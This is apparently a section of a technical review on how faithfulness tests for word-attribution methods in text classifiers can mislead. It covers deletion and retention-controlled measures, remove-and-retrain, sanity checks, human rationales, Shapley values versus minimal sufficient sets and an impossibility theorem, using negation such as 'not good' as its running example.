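I think Ju and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that nobody should use deletion tests to compare attribution methods. The tests do measure something real about the classifier, namely how much its predicted probability falls when words are removed. Occlusion should rank first if that is what someone wants to know, but it is a mistake to present the result as faithfulness in general.

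### Keeping the same amount of text

A test can also favour a method simply because that method's scores leave more words in the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined two "soft" measures from 2024 that scale each word's attribution to between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each word with that probability and measures how well the output is preserved, while Soft-NC removes each word with that probability and measures how much the output changes.

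A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, so it does well on Soft-NS without identifying which words matter. With Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and ranked second of eight methods. Attention kept 17 words and ranked seventh. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal vectors at a time, kept eight and ranked last.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score sᵢ in a text of m words to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words, π:

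(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve. On the film reviews, controlling the amount of text nearly reversed the ranking. Random scores fell from second place to last, while attention and Value Zeroing rose to the top two places.

The best method still depends on which corrected measure is used. The next table lists the method with the best average for each measure. Deletion and insertion here count how often the predicted class changes. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

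| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Value Zeroing | Attention |
| Insertion | DeepLIFT | Saliency |
| Soft-NC, equal retention | Grad-ELLM | Grad-ELLM |
| Soft-NS, equal retention | no clear winner | no clear winner |

Grad-ELLM's lead on Soft-NC is weaker evidence than it looks. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan used the same measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines and then to compare it with the other methods.

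The results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank are more worrying, because many of its sentences contain negation or irony. On the corrected Soft-NC, random scores ranked first with one of the two models and second with the other. Either the attributions were poor on these sentences or the measure couldn't detect good ones.

The measure could well be at fault, because it still keeps or drops each word independently. Suppose "not" and "good" have equal scores and π is 0.5. Both words remain in only a quarter of the altered copies. In another quarter, "good" remains without "not", and the classifier's prediction flips. Equal retention makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it does not keep interacting words together.

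### Retraining after removal

The probability can also fall because removal creates unnatural inputs. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with a constant colour, trains new classifiers from scratch and measures their accuracy. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall sharply.

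On ImageNet photographs, the original classifier was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5%, but classifiers retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original classifier had not been trained on altered images, not because information was lost. With retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by saliency or integrated gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels.

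Retraining means testing a different classifier from the one that needed explaining, which could be a serious problem for negation. Suppose an attribution method correctly ranks "not" first in "not good", and the tester replaces it with a mask. A retrained classifier can learn to treat a mask before "good" as "not". Accuracy then stays high, which makes "not" look unimportant.

Repetition causes a similar problem. If a review also calls the film a waste of time, accuracy may not fall until both phrases are gone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for sudden drops in accuracy as the share of removed features grows. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry a heatmap is.

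### Randomised models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, compares the heatmaps of a trained network with those of the same network after its weights are randomized. If the heatmaps hardly change, they can't be showing what the network learned. The paper also compares the trained network's heatmaps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular image methods, including guided backpropagation, depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

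Integrated gradients seem to pass the sanity checks on text. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied both checks to a BERT classifier, and the heatmaps became quite dissimilar from the originals once the weights were randomized.

However, a method that scored each word by running the classifier on that word alone would pass these checks, because its scores would depend entirely on the weights. In "not good" it would give "good" +2 and "not" 0, missing the negation. The checks can rule out a useless method, but they provide almost no evidence of how well a method handles interactions between words.

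### Words that people marked

The *ERASER* datasets include rationales marked by people, which researchers can compare with the words an attribution method scores highest. Ju and colleagues describe another error, assuming that a model reaches its decisions as people do. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% right. When they deleted the questions and left only the passages and answer options, the model chose the same option as before in 64.0% of cases. A person would surely mark part of the question as important, but a heatmap that gave the question little weight might often reflect the model's decision correctly.

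Wrong predictions are a further difficulty because a human rationale for the correct label can't be expected to explain them, as *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) points out. If a benchmark includes misclassified texts, attribution methods look better when the classifier is more accurate, but if it excludes them, each classifier is tested on a different set of texts.

Their own benchmark avoids human marking by having a classifier predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question, so the sentence with the answer should be the most important. Removing that sentence did change the predictions far more than removing all the others. But whole sentences are too coarse for the problem here, since an attribution method could find the right sentence and still give the wrong importance to the "not" in it.

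An annotator would probably mark the whole phrase "not good". Shapley values give "good" a score of zero both for the classifier that reverses it and for the one that gives it no weight. The scores would agree equally poorly with the annotator for both classifiers, even though zero is the correct score for the second.

### Agreement between methods, and more than one right answer

If people are a poor standard, an alternative is to compare attributions with each other. Some tests reword a text slightly and require the heatmap to stay similar as long as the prediction does. Ju and colleagues also object that the classifier may have reached the same answer in a different way. Replacing "not good" with "bad" keeps the meaning and the label, but the classifier no longer has a negation to process, so a faithful heatmap should change.

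Ju and colleagues tested a classifier that first selects a fifth of the words and then predicts from only those. Replacing 10% of a sentence's words with near-synonyms could make the classifier select entirely different words in 31.8% of sentences, without changing its prediction. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%. They searched for the replacements that changed the selection most, so these figures measure how often such a change is possible, not how often it would happen by chance.

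Agreement between different methods is no better as a standard, since methods can share an error. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, because a prediction can have more than one correct attribution. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, makes this argument with an invented classifier whose rules are fully known:

- If the text contains "very good", the score is 0.9.
- Otherwise, if it contains "nice", the score is 0.7.
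- Otherwise, if it contains "good", the score is 0.6.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.

The classifier returns 0.9 for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very", which makes "nice" about three times as important as "very". Another kind of explanation is a minimal sufficient set, the smallest group of words that gives the same output without the rest. Here that set is "very" and "good", so by this measure "nice" is not important.

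Both answers are correct. The classifier returned 0.9 because the text contains "very good", and it would have used "nice" if "good" had been missing. Camburu's distinction also explains some of the conflict between faithfulness measures. The table compares the two words with the highest Shapley values and the two words in the minimal sufficient set.

| Words | Fall in score when they are removed | Fall in score when only they remain |
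|---|---|---|
| "good", "nice" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "very", "good" | 0.2 | 0 |

The Shapley answer scores much better on comprehensiveness, and the minimal set scores better on sufficiency. Both explanations are correct, so a researcher who reported only one of these measures would wrongly conclude that one of them was faulty.

Minimal sets and Shapley values can also each mislead. Camburu imagines a classifier that adds up opinions about a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste". The smell and taste cancel out, so the minimal set contains only "amazing" and "appearance" and omits the other two opinions. The Shapley values include the other words, but "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the classifier treats those aspects equally.

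For "not good", minimal sets can separate the two classifiers that have identical Shapley values. The classifier that reverses "good" reaches −2 only with both words, while the classifier that adds −2 for "not" and 0 for "good" reaches it with "not" alone. But if the set only has to preserve the label, "not" would be enough for both classifiers whenever the first one gave "not" alone even a slightly negative logit.

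### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some questions about a model can't be answered reliably from certain attributions. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. Linear here means that whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem applies to SHAP and integrated gradients, which have both properties, but not to occlusion or plain gradients, which aren't complete.

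It also needs two assumptions:

- **The feature and the baseline.** The feature varies continuously, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the small range that the question is about.
- **The possible models.** The model can behave in any way of interest inside that range and follow a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

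Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to the feature within the range, such as rising or falling. Someone who sees only the attributions has to decide which is true. Let specificity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing, because a complete score also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both.

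This result applies to two practical questions. The first is whether increasing a feature would raise the output, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know. The second is whether the output reacts at all to small changes in a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the model should ignore.

The theorem means that using a SHAP score to answer these questions requires further knowledge of the model, not that every SHAP score is worthless. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, where SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

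None of these experiments used text, and the proof doesn't directly cover a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features only if they have more than a few values. But the two classifiers with identical Shapley values show the same problem without relying on the proof. In one classifier, deleting "not" raises the logit by 4 and deleting "good" raises it by 2, while in the other the increases are 2 and 0.

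*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that single-feature scores can fail even on extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume a rich class of models. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features, which fits the case for scoring "not good" as a pair.

### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues mainly advise defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They calculate how many runs this would take for ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, if the output can't change faster than the input. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of the models that react to the watermark, with no false alarms.

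Negation can be much easier to test. To find out without a heatmap whether a sentiment classifier reverses an adjective's sentiment when it is negated, one can run the classifier on "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", then repeat this with other adjectives and in full sentences.

We also need to specify whether the question is about the data or the classifier. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. It also lists pixel flipping, an image version of the deletion test. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn which features are associated with the label. But if reviews contain "not good" and "not bad" equally often, "not" by itself has no association with the label either. A classifier still needs "not" to interpret both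 phrases correctly, so an attribution should give it credit.

Another option, proposed by Jacovi and Goldberg, is to grade explanation methods by how faithful they are for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so a critic can always find a counterexample to its faithfulness.

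Grading by kind of input suits negation well, because an average over a whole test set can hide poor performance on it. Suppose a method scores 0.9 on ordinary sentences and 0.3 on those that turn on a negation. If only 5% of the test sentences turn on a negation, the average is still 0.87. Reporting the score for those sentences separately would reveal the weakness, provided that the measure works on them, which a deletion curve doesn't for the reasons above.

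Direct tests are also limited, because they cover only what someone thought to test. Nobody testing how well a newsgroup classifier recognizes religious topics would have thought to try the word "Posting". A heatmap can highlight such a word even if its scores are unreliable, and a few runs of the classifier can then show whether the word matters.
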